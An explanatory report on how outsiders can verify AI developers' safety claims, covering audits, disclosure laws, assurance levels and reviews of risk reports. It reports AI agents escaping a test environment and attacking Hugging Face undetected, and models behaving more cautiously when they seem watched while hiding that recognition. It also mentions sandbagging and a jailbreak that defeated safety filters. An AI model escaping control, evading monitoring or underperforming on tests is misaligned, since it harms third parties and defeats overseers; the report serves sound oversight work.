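# Verifying Responsible AI Development: What Institutional, Software and Hardware Mechanisms Can Show

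## What counts as a verifiable claim about AI development?

Verifying AI development means checking, from outside a company, whether its statements about its AI systems and conduct are true. The companies that build the most capable systems say, for example, that they tested a model for dangerous abilities or followed their own safety rules before releasing it. Customers, regulators and rival companies can read these statements and try the finished product, but they usually cannot see the training data, the full test results, the discussions that led to a release, or how the company used its computers.

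By 2020 more than 80 AI organizations had published ethical principles, and critics were accusing some of them of "ethics washing". The principles were not binding, and outsiders had little means of telling whether a company acted on them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) compared AI with air travel. Airline passengers rely on the technologies, laws and institutions that surround the manufacturer rather than on its publicity about safety, and AI had few equivalents.

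### The 2020 report and its ten mechanisms

The report grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, with participants from universities, industry laboratories and civil society groups. The organizers originally planned to write about trust in AI development generally. While writing, and partly in response to reviewers, they narrowed the subject to developers' claims and how to check them.

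"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that people can support or undermine with evidence and arguments. The sample claims in its appendix vary widely in how well they fit this definition. "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" is a fairly good one, because anyone with the protocols and the access records can look for a breach. A promise to act in line with society's interests is much worse, because it is hard to say what finding would refute it.

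A claim can meet this definition without being certain. In computer science, "formal verification" means mathematically proving that a program has some property under stated assumptions, but most claims about AI development can only be shown to be more or less likely. To find a way to combine partial evidence, Brundage and colleagues looked to industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers write assurance cases. An assurance case begins with a top-level claim, for instance that a power plant is safe, and breaks it into smaller claims. Explicit arguments link these claims to evidence from test results, design documents and past experience. Anything the engineers assert without support counts as an assumption, which critics can challenge directly.

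The authors then sorted the means of producing evidence into three families, with ten mechanisms among them.

| Family | Mechanism | In a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party auditing | independent experts check claims against confidential information |
| Institutional | Red team exercises | people play the attacker to find flaws |
| Institutional | Bias and safety bounties | developers pay outsiders who report problems |
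| Institutional | Sharing of AI incidents | developers publish cases of harmful or unexpected behavior |
| Software | Audit trails | records of the steps by which people built and used a system |
| Software | Interpretability | research into how a model arrives at its outputs |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | techniques that protect data or models during training and use |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | chip features that guard data and models against theft or tampering |
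| Hardware | High-precision compute measurement | detailed accounts of the computation a project used |
| Hardware | Compute support for academia | public funding so that academics can test industry's claims |

OpenAI, which employed several of the authors, announced that it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms. It did not say which ones or by when, so the announcement was hard to check.

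Much has changed since the 2020 report. Developing a leading general-purpose model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Advocates of outside auditing now include a nonprofit institute that Miles Brundage, the 2020 report's first author, launched in January 2026 (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Nvidia's recent generations of specialized AI chips have security features that such chips lacked in 2020. Yet developers still generally give evaluators black-box access, which lets them question a model and read its answers but not look inside it, according to Harack's *AI Verification* (2026).

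### How developers train, test and serve a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers, with each layer passing numbers to the next. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. Training sets the weights. The network processes an example, and an algorithm measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned. They are stored as a very large computer file, and anyone with that file and machines that can run it has the model. Further training changes the file and may change the model's behavior.

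The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI development as a series of stages. Developers first collect and filter data, much of it from the internet. Pre-training, the stage that takes the most computation, then runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of AI accelerators. These are chips designed to favor AI calculations over general computing, and the best-known kind is the data-center graphics processing unit, or GPU. The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and by rewarding some outputs and penalizing others. They typically alternate between refining and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so a model passes through many versions, and each test result applies to only one of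 them.

Before release, developers build the model into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Some systems include filters that block harmful requests or answers. An outsider who sees the product refuse a dangerous request therefore cannot easily tell whether the refusal comes from the model's weights or from a filter, which the company could switch off for its own staff or selected customers. Once the system is in service, accelerators run the model to answer users, which is called inference. Training and inference are both workloads and can run on the same machines.

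### Correctness and completeness

The verifier is the party that checks a claim, such as a customer, an auditor, a regulator, a competitor or a foreign state. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) takes the term from computer security, where a "prover", who may be lying, tries to convince a "verifier" that a claim is true.

Imagine a developer called Northmoor. It declares that it trained its new model on 20,000 accelerators over 90 days. If each chip kept up 400 trillion operations a second, the total is

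20,000 chips × (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An auditor checks the records of the run and finds the figure accurate. But Northmoor had 50,000 accelerators during those 90 days, or 4.5 million chip-days, and the declared run used 1.8 million. Northmoor may have used the other 2.7 million to answer customers or to train a second, more capable model in secret, or the chips may have stood idle. Everything in the declaration is true, but a reader who took it for an account of all Northmoor's training could be badly wrong. Brundage and colleagues had such a case in mind in 2020 when they argued for better measurement of computing power, which might let an auditor notice that an organization had more of it than it reported using on the audited project.

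A developer's declaration is correct if what it says is true, and complete if it includes everything the developer should have declared. Both terms come from nuclear inspection. For about twenty years, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, concentrated on the material and sites that states had declared to it. Then, in 1991, a secret weapons program came to light in Iraq. Laura Rockwood, a lawyer at the agency from 1985 to 2013, describes what followed in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. In September 1991, member states asked the agency to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's nuclear inventory, and over the following years inspectors moved from judging each facility separately to judging a state's nuclear activities as a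 whole. The IAEA concedes that its earlier system had "limited capability" to deal with completeness.

Completeness is the harder of the two to establish because it requires showing that something is absent. Hans Blix, then head of the agency, told its board in the 1990s that no safeguards system could give absolute assurance that a state had no undeclared nuclear activities. Inspectors can still look for signs of such activities, and a thorough search that finds none is evidence that there are none. In 2003 the agency told the UN Security Council that it could not prove a negative about Iraq, but it had searched for signs of a revived weapons program and found none. It concluded that Iraq had not resumed the program, and Rockwood points out that this turned out to be right.

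Researchers have applied this experience to AI. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's tools one by one. Baker and colleagues used an IAEA framework to divide verification into two tasks, checking that declared uses of large-scale computing power follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. A prover who wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the verifier does less well. Even excellent evidence about declared training is therefore worth little if a developer can train in secret.

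### Honest, careless or deceptive

The evidence a verifier needs depends on what it assumes about the developer. Suppose Northmoor states that it completed its published safety tests before it released the model. A verifier that assumes the company is honest and competent can accept a signed statement. If the company might be careless, the statement could be sincere but wrong, so the verifier will want the dates of the tests and the record of who approved the release, and may want to rerun a few tests. If the company might deceive, these records are much less useful, because the people who wrote them could have rewritten them. The verifier then needs evidence that Northmoor could not have forged, or a source that Northmoor does not control.

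*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits. An audit at the lowest level typically lasts a few weeks. The auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, but they can find glaring gaps. At the second level, they spend months gathering direct evidence and can catch negligence and cherry-picked test results, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Neither kind of audit would detect an undisclosed training run. At the third level, auditors have full access over several years and could find most concealment, including major hidden runs, if computing power is accounted for well enough. The fourth level is for cases in which auditors must allow for a well-resourced company that cheats at every opportunity. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet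 feasible and thought they would not be ready before 2027, even with heavy investment.

A firm that buys a chatbot service may reasonably worry more about carelessness than fraud. Two governments bound by a treaty must worry about fraud at least as much, so the Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* makes pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics. A tool can therefore meet the firm's standard but not the governments'. Harack thinks the security features of current chips are probably good enough for verifying commercial models, but would not count on them if the United States or China tried hard to break them.

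### Five test claims

Since mechanisms differ so much in what they can show, it helps to hold them against the same few statements. Northmoor makes five.

- Claim A: the model in use is the one that Northmoor tested. This is false if the company trained the model further after the tests, or if it quietly serves customers a smaller, cheaper model.
- Claim B: the model lacks a given dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, or lacks a hidden aim. A single successful demonstration refutes the claim. Failed attempts support it only as far as the testers were skilled and the model was not deliberately underperforming.
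- Claim C: Northmoor followed its published safety procedure. The evidence here concerns people and dates, for example whether the tests were over before the managers decided to release.
- Claim D: the training run used the stated data and the stated amount of computation, in this case 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Claim E: no undeclared training is taking place, at Northmoor or on computers that it rents elsewhere.

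Claims A to D can, in principle, be settled by examining things that Northmoor has acknowledged to exist. Claim E, which is about completeness, usually needs a threshold to be checkable at all. Baker and colleagues limit themselves to activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly because methods based on sampling and approximation may fail to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

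The claims also depend on one another. A good result on claim B is of little use to a customer unless claim A also holds, because the testers examined one set of weights and the customer may be using a different set. Northmoor could also satisfy A, B, C and D for the model it sells while training a more dangerous one in a building that no inspector has visited.

### Claims that resist checking

All five statements can be checked because they are narrow. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified, and they described a tension between making a claim verifiable and making it general. A verifier can establish a model's score on a particular safety test far more easily than it can establish that the model is safe, which is what the public cares about. Baker and colleagues find the same difficulty with rules between states. Proof that a model scored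 below some limit on a risk test does not show that the limit was right or that the test measured the right thing.

Verification alone does not make a developer behave responsibly. Outsiders may not check a company's claims even when they could. Consumers who care about privacy, for instance, often choose a product for convenience or out of brand loyalty. A company may also face no consequences when a claim is shown to be false, particularly if the people it harmed have little political power. "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (Brundage et al., 2020) therefore also calls for regulation, to make developers produce evidence for their important claims and to limit uses of AI where the means of ensuring responsible development are missing.

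## What do public commitments and disclosure laws make checkable?

Many AI companies say they release a model only when it is safe, but outsiders cannot test that claim. To make it verifiable, a company must first promise specific actions. Northmoor might promise to test every new model for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, to finish the tests before release, and to hold back any model that scores above a stated limit. It must then publish the promise with a date, so that it cannot quietly change the terms. Someone must compare what Northmoor does with what it promised, and a breach must have consequences for the company, such as a fine, a lost contract or damage to its reputation.

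Developers call such documents safety frameworks. A typical framework names the dangers the company worries about, the level of ability at which a model needs extra protection, and the people who decide on release. Some developers also write safety cases, which are assurance cases for a single model and a particular use. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

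### A dispute over wording

OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to keep them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards, although the model had reached the "high risk" threshold. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to act on its own over long periods (Fortune, 2026). It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said that it had clarified the point in the safety report it released with the model.

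The Midas Project needed only two public documents to raise the question. But the argument depended on what the promise meant, and the company that wrote the promise also interpreted it, in a report released with the model at issue. A framework supports claim C only if two readers with the same evidence would agree on whether the company followed it.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text is less than 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

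1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the companies should make sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
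4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and from the auditors.

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies promised only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

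A company that ignores these commitments faces no stated consequence. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and safety advocates replied that this does not make it enforceable (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

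The dated promises are quite easy to check. On January 1, 2027, a journalist can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. The promises about quality are much harder to test. The signatories agreed to "robust" controls without defining the word, and weak internal standards would still satisfy a promise to have internal standards. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and, as Stan points out, there is no deadline for finishing the audit. How much the auditor can establish will depend on its access and independence, which the accord leaves almost entirely unspecified.

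### Duties with penalties behind them

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, makes some of these promises legally binding. It applies mainly to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company still chooses most of the content, but under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), breaking its own framework is a violation of the law. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, which could help a later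 investigator.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Fortune that the law requires little of companies: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly". The law's defenders see the freedom to choose a plan as deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and has public bodies verify it.

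Verification is limited so far. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, normally every three months, but SB 53 gives it no right to test a model or inspect the records behind a summary. Only the attorney general can sue, and the attorney general can also demand documents. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced one such demand, a subpoena to OpenAI.

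New York's RAISE Act takes much of its text from SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A few of its differences from SB 53 make verification easier. California requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, while the bill on the New York State Senate site requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. New York is also creating a dedicated office within its financial regulator. Large developers must file a statement with the office, renew it every two years and pay the office's costs. However, lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a company now risks at most $1 million the first time it breaks the law and $3 million each time after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York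 Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Federal action could still weaken both state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In November 2026, though, Singer and colleagues were still advising California on how to implement SB 53, and they noted that Illinois had adopted a similar framework.

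In the European Union, a regulator has access to more information than the public does. Under the Artificial Intelligence Act (2024), providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documentation, including test results, for the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as carrying "systemic risk" unless the provider shows otherwise, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk. The Commission can demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model.

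The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a framework and send the AI Office a report on each high-risk model, but they publish summaries only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risk. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, so it is still bound by the act but cannot use the code to show compliance. The act's duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and its timetable gave the Commission the power to enforce them from August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

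| | What the company must publish | Who checks | Highest penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | A timetable for technical controls | An auditor it hires and a committee of its board | None |
| SB 53 | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments at release | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, with a more detailed framework | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
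| EU AI Act | Summary of training data | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states exempt statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The EU fine covers, among other things, incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. If Northmoor had annual revenue of $10 billion, the largest fine for a single false statement would be $1 million in California, or 0.01% of revenue, and $300 million in the EU. The Californian fine might lead a careless company to check its statements more closely, but it would do little to deter a company willing to deceive to protect a profitable model. Publicity and the costs of a court case might deter such a company more.

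Northmoor's declared run, at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is also well above the European threshold and below the American one. Unless Northmoor used much more compute on further training, or had a larger model elsewhere, neither state law would apply to it. Whether a company is above a threshold depends on a figure that the company itself calculates, which is the subject of claim D. California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem, since it told the state's Department of Technology, which must review the definitions every year, to prefer ones that outsiders can verify.

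### A promise that the company withdrew

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic made an unusually demanding promise to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. That decision was among critics' complaints when the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that November calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

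Because the promise was public, outsiders could see that Anthropic had dropped it and could object, but they could not make the company keep it. SB 53 would not have helped them, since it lets a large developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. There are reasons to allow such changes, since a company may learn that one of its tests is useless, and a pause by one developer may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But a company is most likely to want to change a rule when the rule is about to constrain it. A customer who relies on claim C therefore needs to know which version of the procedure applied on the day of release, and a verifier should at least ask for archived, dated copies.

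### Thirty-five seconds

OpenAI also stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This claim is more precise than most safety statements, and one slower halt would refute it, but outsiders cannot confirm it from the statement alone.

An outsider would first need to know what the figure covers. It might be the longest time OpenAI has recorded or only a typical one. The "jobs" might include every training run, test and internal agent, or leave out those on rented machines. A program that the model has started on another computer may also keep running after the model's output is stopped.

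The outsider would then need to watch halts happen, preferably at moments OpenAI did not choose and on jobs drawn at random from a complete list. If one halt in twenty took too long, the chance that 59 random drills would all succeed would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. An outsider who saw 59 successes could therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate was below one in twenty. Showing with the same confidence that it was below one in a hundred would take about 299 drills without a failure. Neither result would apply to jobs missing from the list.

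Even a perfect score would not cover the time it takes someone to realize that a shutdown is needed and order it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office.

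### What employees can reveal

A reader of Northmoor's published documents can find contradictions in them but may have no reason to suspect that a test or training run was left out. An employee may know about the omission, and whistleblower laws are meant to make it safe for that employee to speak up.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior, and the company may not punish them or use a contract to silence them. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel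 and send monthly updates to the person who used it. Directors receive the channel's reports every quarter, except for any director the employee has accused.

This group may exclude an engineer who schedules training runs, even though that engineer may well know more about claim E than anyone on the safety team. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but not every worrying project is illegal. The listed recipients also do not include journalists, who often learn of such matters first. On the day of the White House accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from people inside the company months before its models started breaking into other organizations' computers (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. The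 EU act extends the Union's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the act.

Silence from employees is some evidence that a company is hiding nothing, and the evidence is stronger when more people would have to know. If each person who knew of a hidden run had a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be about 10% with five people and about 64% with fifty. The 2% is invented, and colleagues influence one another, so the real figures could be very different. Still, a large run involves many people and is probably harder to keep quiet than a skipped test that only two managers know about.

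### Are voluntary commitments more than publicity?

Voluntary commitments are quicker than legislation. California's legislature took almost nine months to pass SB 53, which came into force three months later, whereas the signatories of the White House accord set deadlines three and four months after signing. Companies can also try out a practice before anyone knows how to write it into law. According to the legislature's findings, the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice before SB 53 made them compulsory. The accord also allows for later legislation, stating that it "may make sense to codify these steps".

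Critics say that a company gets credit the day it signs, while any burden comes much later. A voluntary accord can also take the place of a law. Basu says the accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of AI safety failures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, both welcomed it, but Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

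Public assurances can be used against the company that gave them, which partly answers the critics. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, a gap that its author, Scott Wiener, calls a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). California still sued OpenAI in November 2026, under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it broke its own internal policies. These are only allegations, but it would have been harder to accuse OpenAI of misleading anyone if it had promised nothing. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

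The critics still seem to have the stronger argument about promises that set no date, define no terms and give no reader a right to see the evidence. Their criticism applies to the accord's promise of "robust" controls, but largely not to its deadline for hiring an auditor.

### Claims C and E

To check claim C, others need a published procedure against which to judge Northmoor's conduct, and commitments and disclosure laws supply one. A release report that leaves out a promised test is good evidence of a breach, or at least a reason to ask about it. A report that includes the test shows only that Northmoor says it ran the test, so a verifier that suspects deception will need further evidence.

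These laws help much less with checking Claim E. California and New York require release reports when a company makes a model available to others, so a model that stays inside the company needs none. The confidential summaries cover internal use, but they include only what the company chose to assess. Legal force does not guarantee a full account either. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and refused to give details of every incident it knew of. The EU act helps more, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, which may be before training ends. But that duty is aimed at models intended for the European market, and the Commission relies on the provider to count training compute honestly.

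Northmoor's declared training run left 2.7 million chip-days unexplained. At the same rate of work, those chip-days amount to about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the reporting threshold in California and New York. The company could have used them all to train a second model for internal use without having to report it to either state.

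## What can an outside auditor establish?

Anyone can read in Northmoor's release report that the company tested whether its model would help with biological weapons, but an auditor can ask to see the tests. In their 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI auditing" as a third party with deep access to non-public information rigorously checking a leading developer's safety and security claims. Few outside assessments meet that definition so far, because most assessors work from public documents and the public product.

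An audit has several stages, and each can limit what the auditors learn. The company and the auditors agree on what to examine and which standard to apply, and the company grants access. The auditors test the model, read records, interview staff and record their findings. The company points out factual errors and may remove secrets before publication. Later, someone should check whether the company fixed the faults the auditors found.

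### Auditing a model or a company

Claim B, that Northmoor's model lacks a dangerous ability or hidden aim, is about a set of weights, so auditors with a copy of the model and enough time could examine it without meeting anyone at the company. To check Claim C, that Northmoor followed its safety procedure, auditors need to know what people did, including when the tests were run, who saw the results, and whether anyone overruled a warning. Even a perfect test of the model would not answer these questions.

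Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes decisions. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, Northmoor's chatbot might pass an audit because it refuses every dangerous request, even though the company's engineers use an unfiltered version on a network that a thief could break into. But an audit of the whole company gives less exact answers. Testers can repeat a test and compare the scores, but auditors have to judge whether the safety team could really have stopped a release, and two careful auditors might disagree.

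### What counts as a pass?

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules. AI auditors have no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, according to *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko). They can apply laws, industry practice and the company's own policies, but these may be vague. Ajeya Cotra of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather outside investigators produce new evidence about the risk, as scientists do, than audit the claims that companies happen to make.

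Even with a numerical threshold, an outside auditor may be unable to establish whether a developer has crossed it. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

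In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July 2026 models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement may have been true, but it made the company sound more certain than it was, and only someone with the private version could have known that.

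### What each level of access allows

In 2024 Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than prompt a model. A tester who can only send prompts has to guess which wording might bring out a hidden ability. An auditor with the weights can calculate how a small change to the prompt would affect the probability of a forbidden answer, and use that to improve the prompt step by step.

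The auditor can also train the model further on a few examples so that it stops refusing. If it then gives useful answers about weapons, and the examples did not supply the knowledge, the model already had the ability and its refusals had hidden it. Casper and colleagues also called for "outside-the-box" access to materials such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

| Access | What auditors can do | What they can conclude | What stays open |
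|---|---|---|---|
| Public information | Compare promises with published results | The company left something out or contradicted itself | Whether the published results are true |
| Black-box | Send prompts and score the answers | The model can do something dangerous | Abilities behind refusals or filters |
| White-box | Search for harmful prompts by calculation, retrain the model, study its internal activity | A dangerous ability is probably absent, if a thorough search finds none | What the company did with the model, and whether it has others |
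| Internal documents and staff | Check dates, approvals and raw results; interview the people involved | The company probably followed its procedure, or did not | Records that it forged or withheld |

Giving auditors more access also increases the number of people who could leak or steal something valuable. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing arrangements from other industries, such as letting only part of the audit team see certain material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system might summarize material that is too sensitive to share directly.

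Documents alone may not help an auditor much. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," Chiodo said.

The four assurance levels described earlier come from the paper that accompanied the launch of Brundage's nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). They grade how much an auditor has to take on trust. The first level matches the best current practice and mainly supports conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for frontier AI in general. The second gives auditors more access and a wider view of the company, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The Decoder describes the fourth as "treaty-grade". A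 first-level audit could give Northmoor's customers some evidence on claim B. For claim C they would want at least the second level, and even then they would have to assume that Northmoor had not set out to deceive its auditors.

### Searching for faults

In red team exercises and bounty programs, people look for flaws in a model or its safeguards. A search that finds nothing shows only that these people did not succeed in the time they had.

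Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a 2024 trial in which the company offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could defeat a new set of filters with a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets a model to answer a list of forbidden questions. More than 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it, and nobody succeeded. In February 2025 Anthropic put online a revised version that refused fewer harmless requests. Within about a week, four people had passed all eight levels of the new challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Since the filters had changed, the later result does not prove that the first group overlooked a flaw. But if Anthropic had stopped after the first trial, it could have advertised an estimated 3,000 hours of attacks without a defeat.

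Auditors can sometimes estimate how many flaws a search has missed. Suppose two red teams work separately on Northmoor's model. One finds 20 flaws and the other 15, with 5 flaws on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so it may have found roughly a quarter of all the flaws, for a total of 60. Together the teams found 30, so about 30 would remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the true number is probably higher.

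### Models that recognize a test

A test shows how a model behaves during the test. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, Krywko reports. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognized the user. Newer models' reasoning no longer shows this recognition, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, so the behavior is harder for auditors to spot.

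This undermines good results on claim B more than bad ones, because a model that refuses to give dangerous help during a test might still give it to a real customer. If the model does give such help during the test, the auditor knows that it can.

Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Steinhardt is not convinced by sampling random conversations, because it does not let auditors anticipate new problems. The concern is reasonable, since very few real conversations will contain the rare request that an auditor worries about. Auditors can still compare the sample with test results. If Northmoor's model is noticeably more careful in tests than in similar customer conversations, its test results probably make it look safer than it is.

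### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so its reviewers could see what Anthropic planned to leave out. They acknowledged that their practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

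The next year METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests, and it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. A customer who read only the conclusion would not have known how weak the argument for it was.

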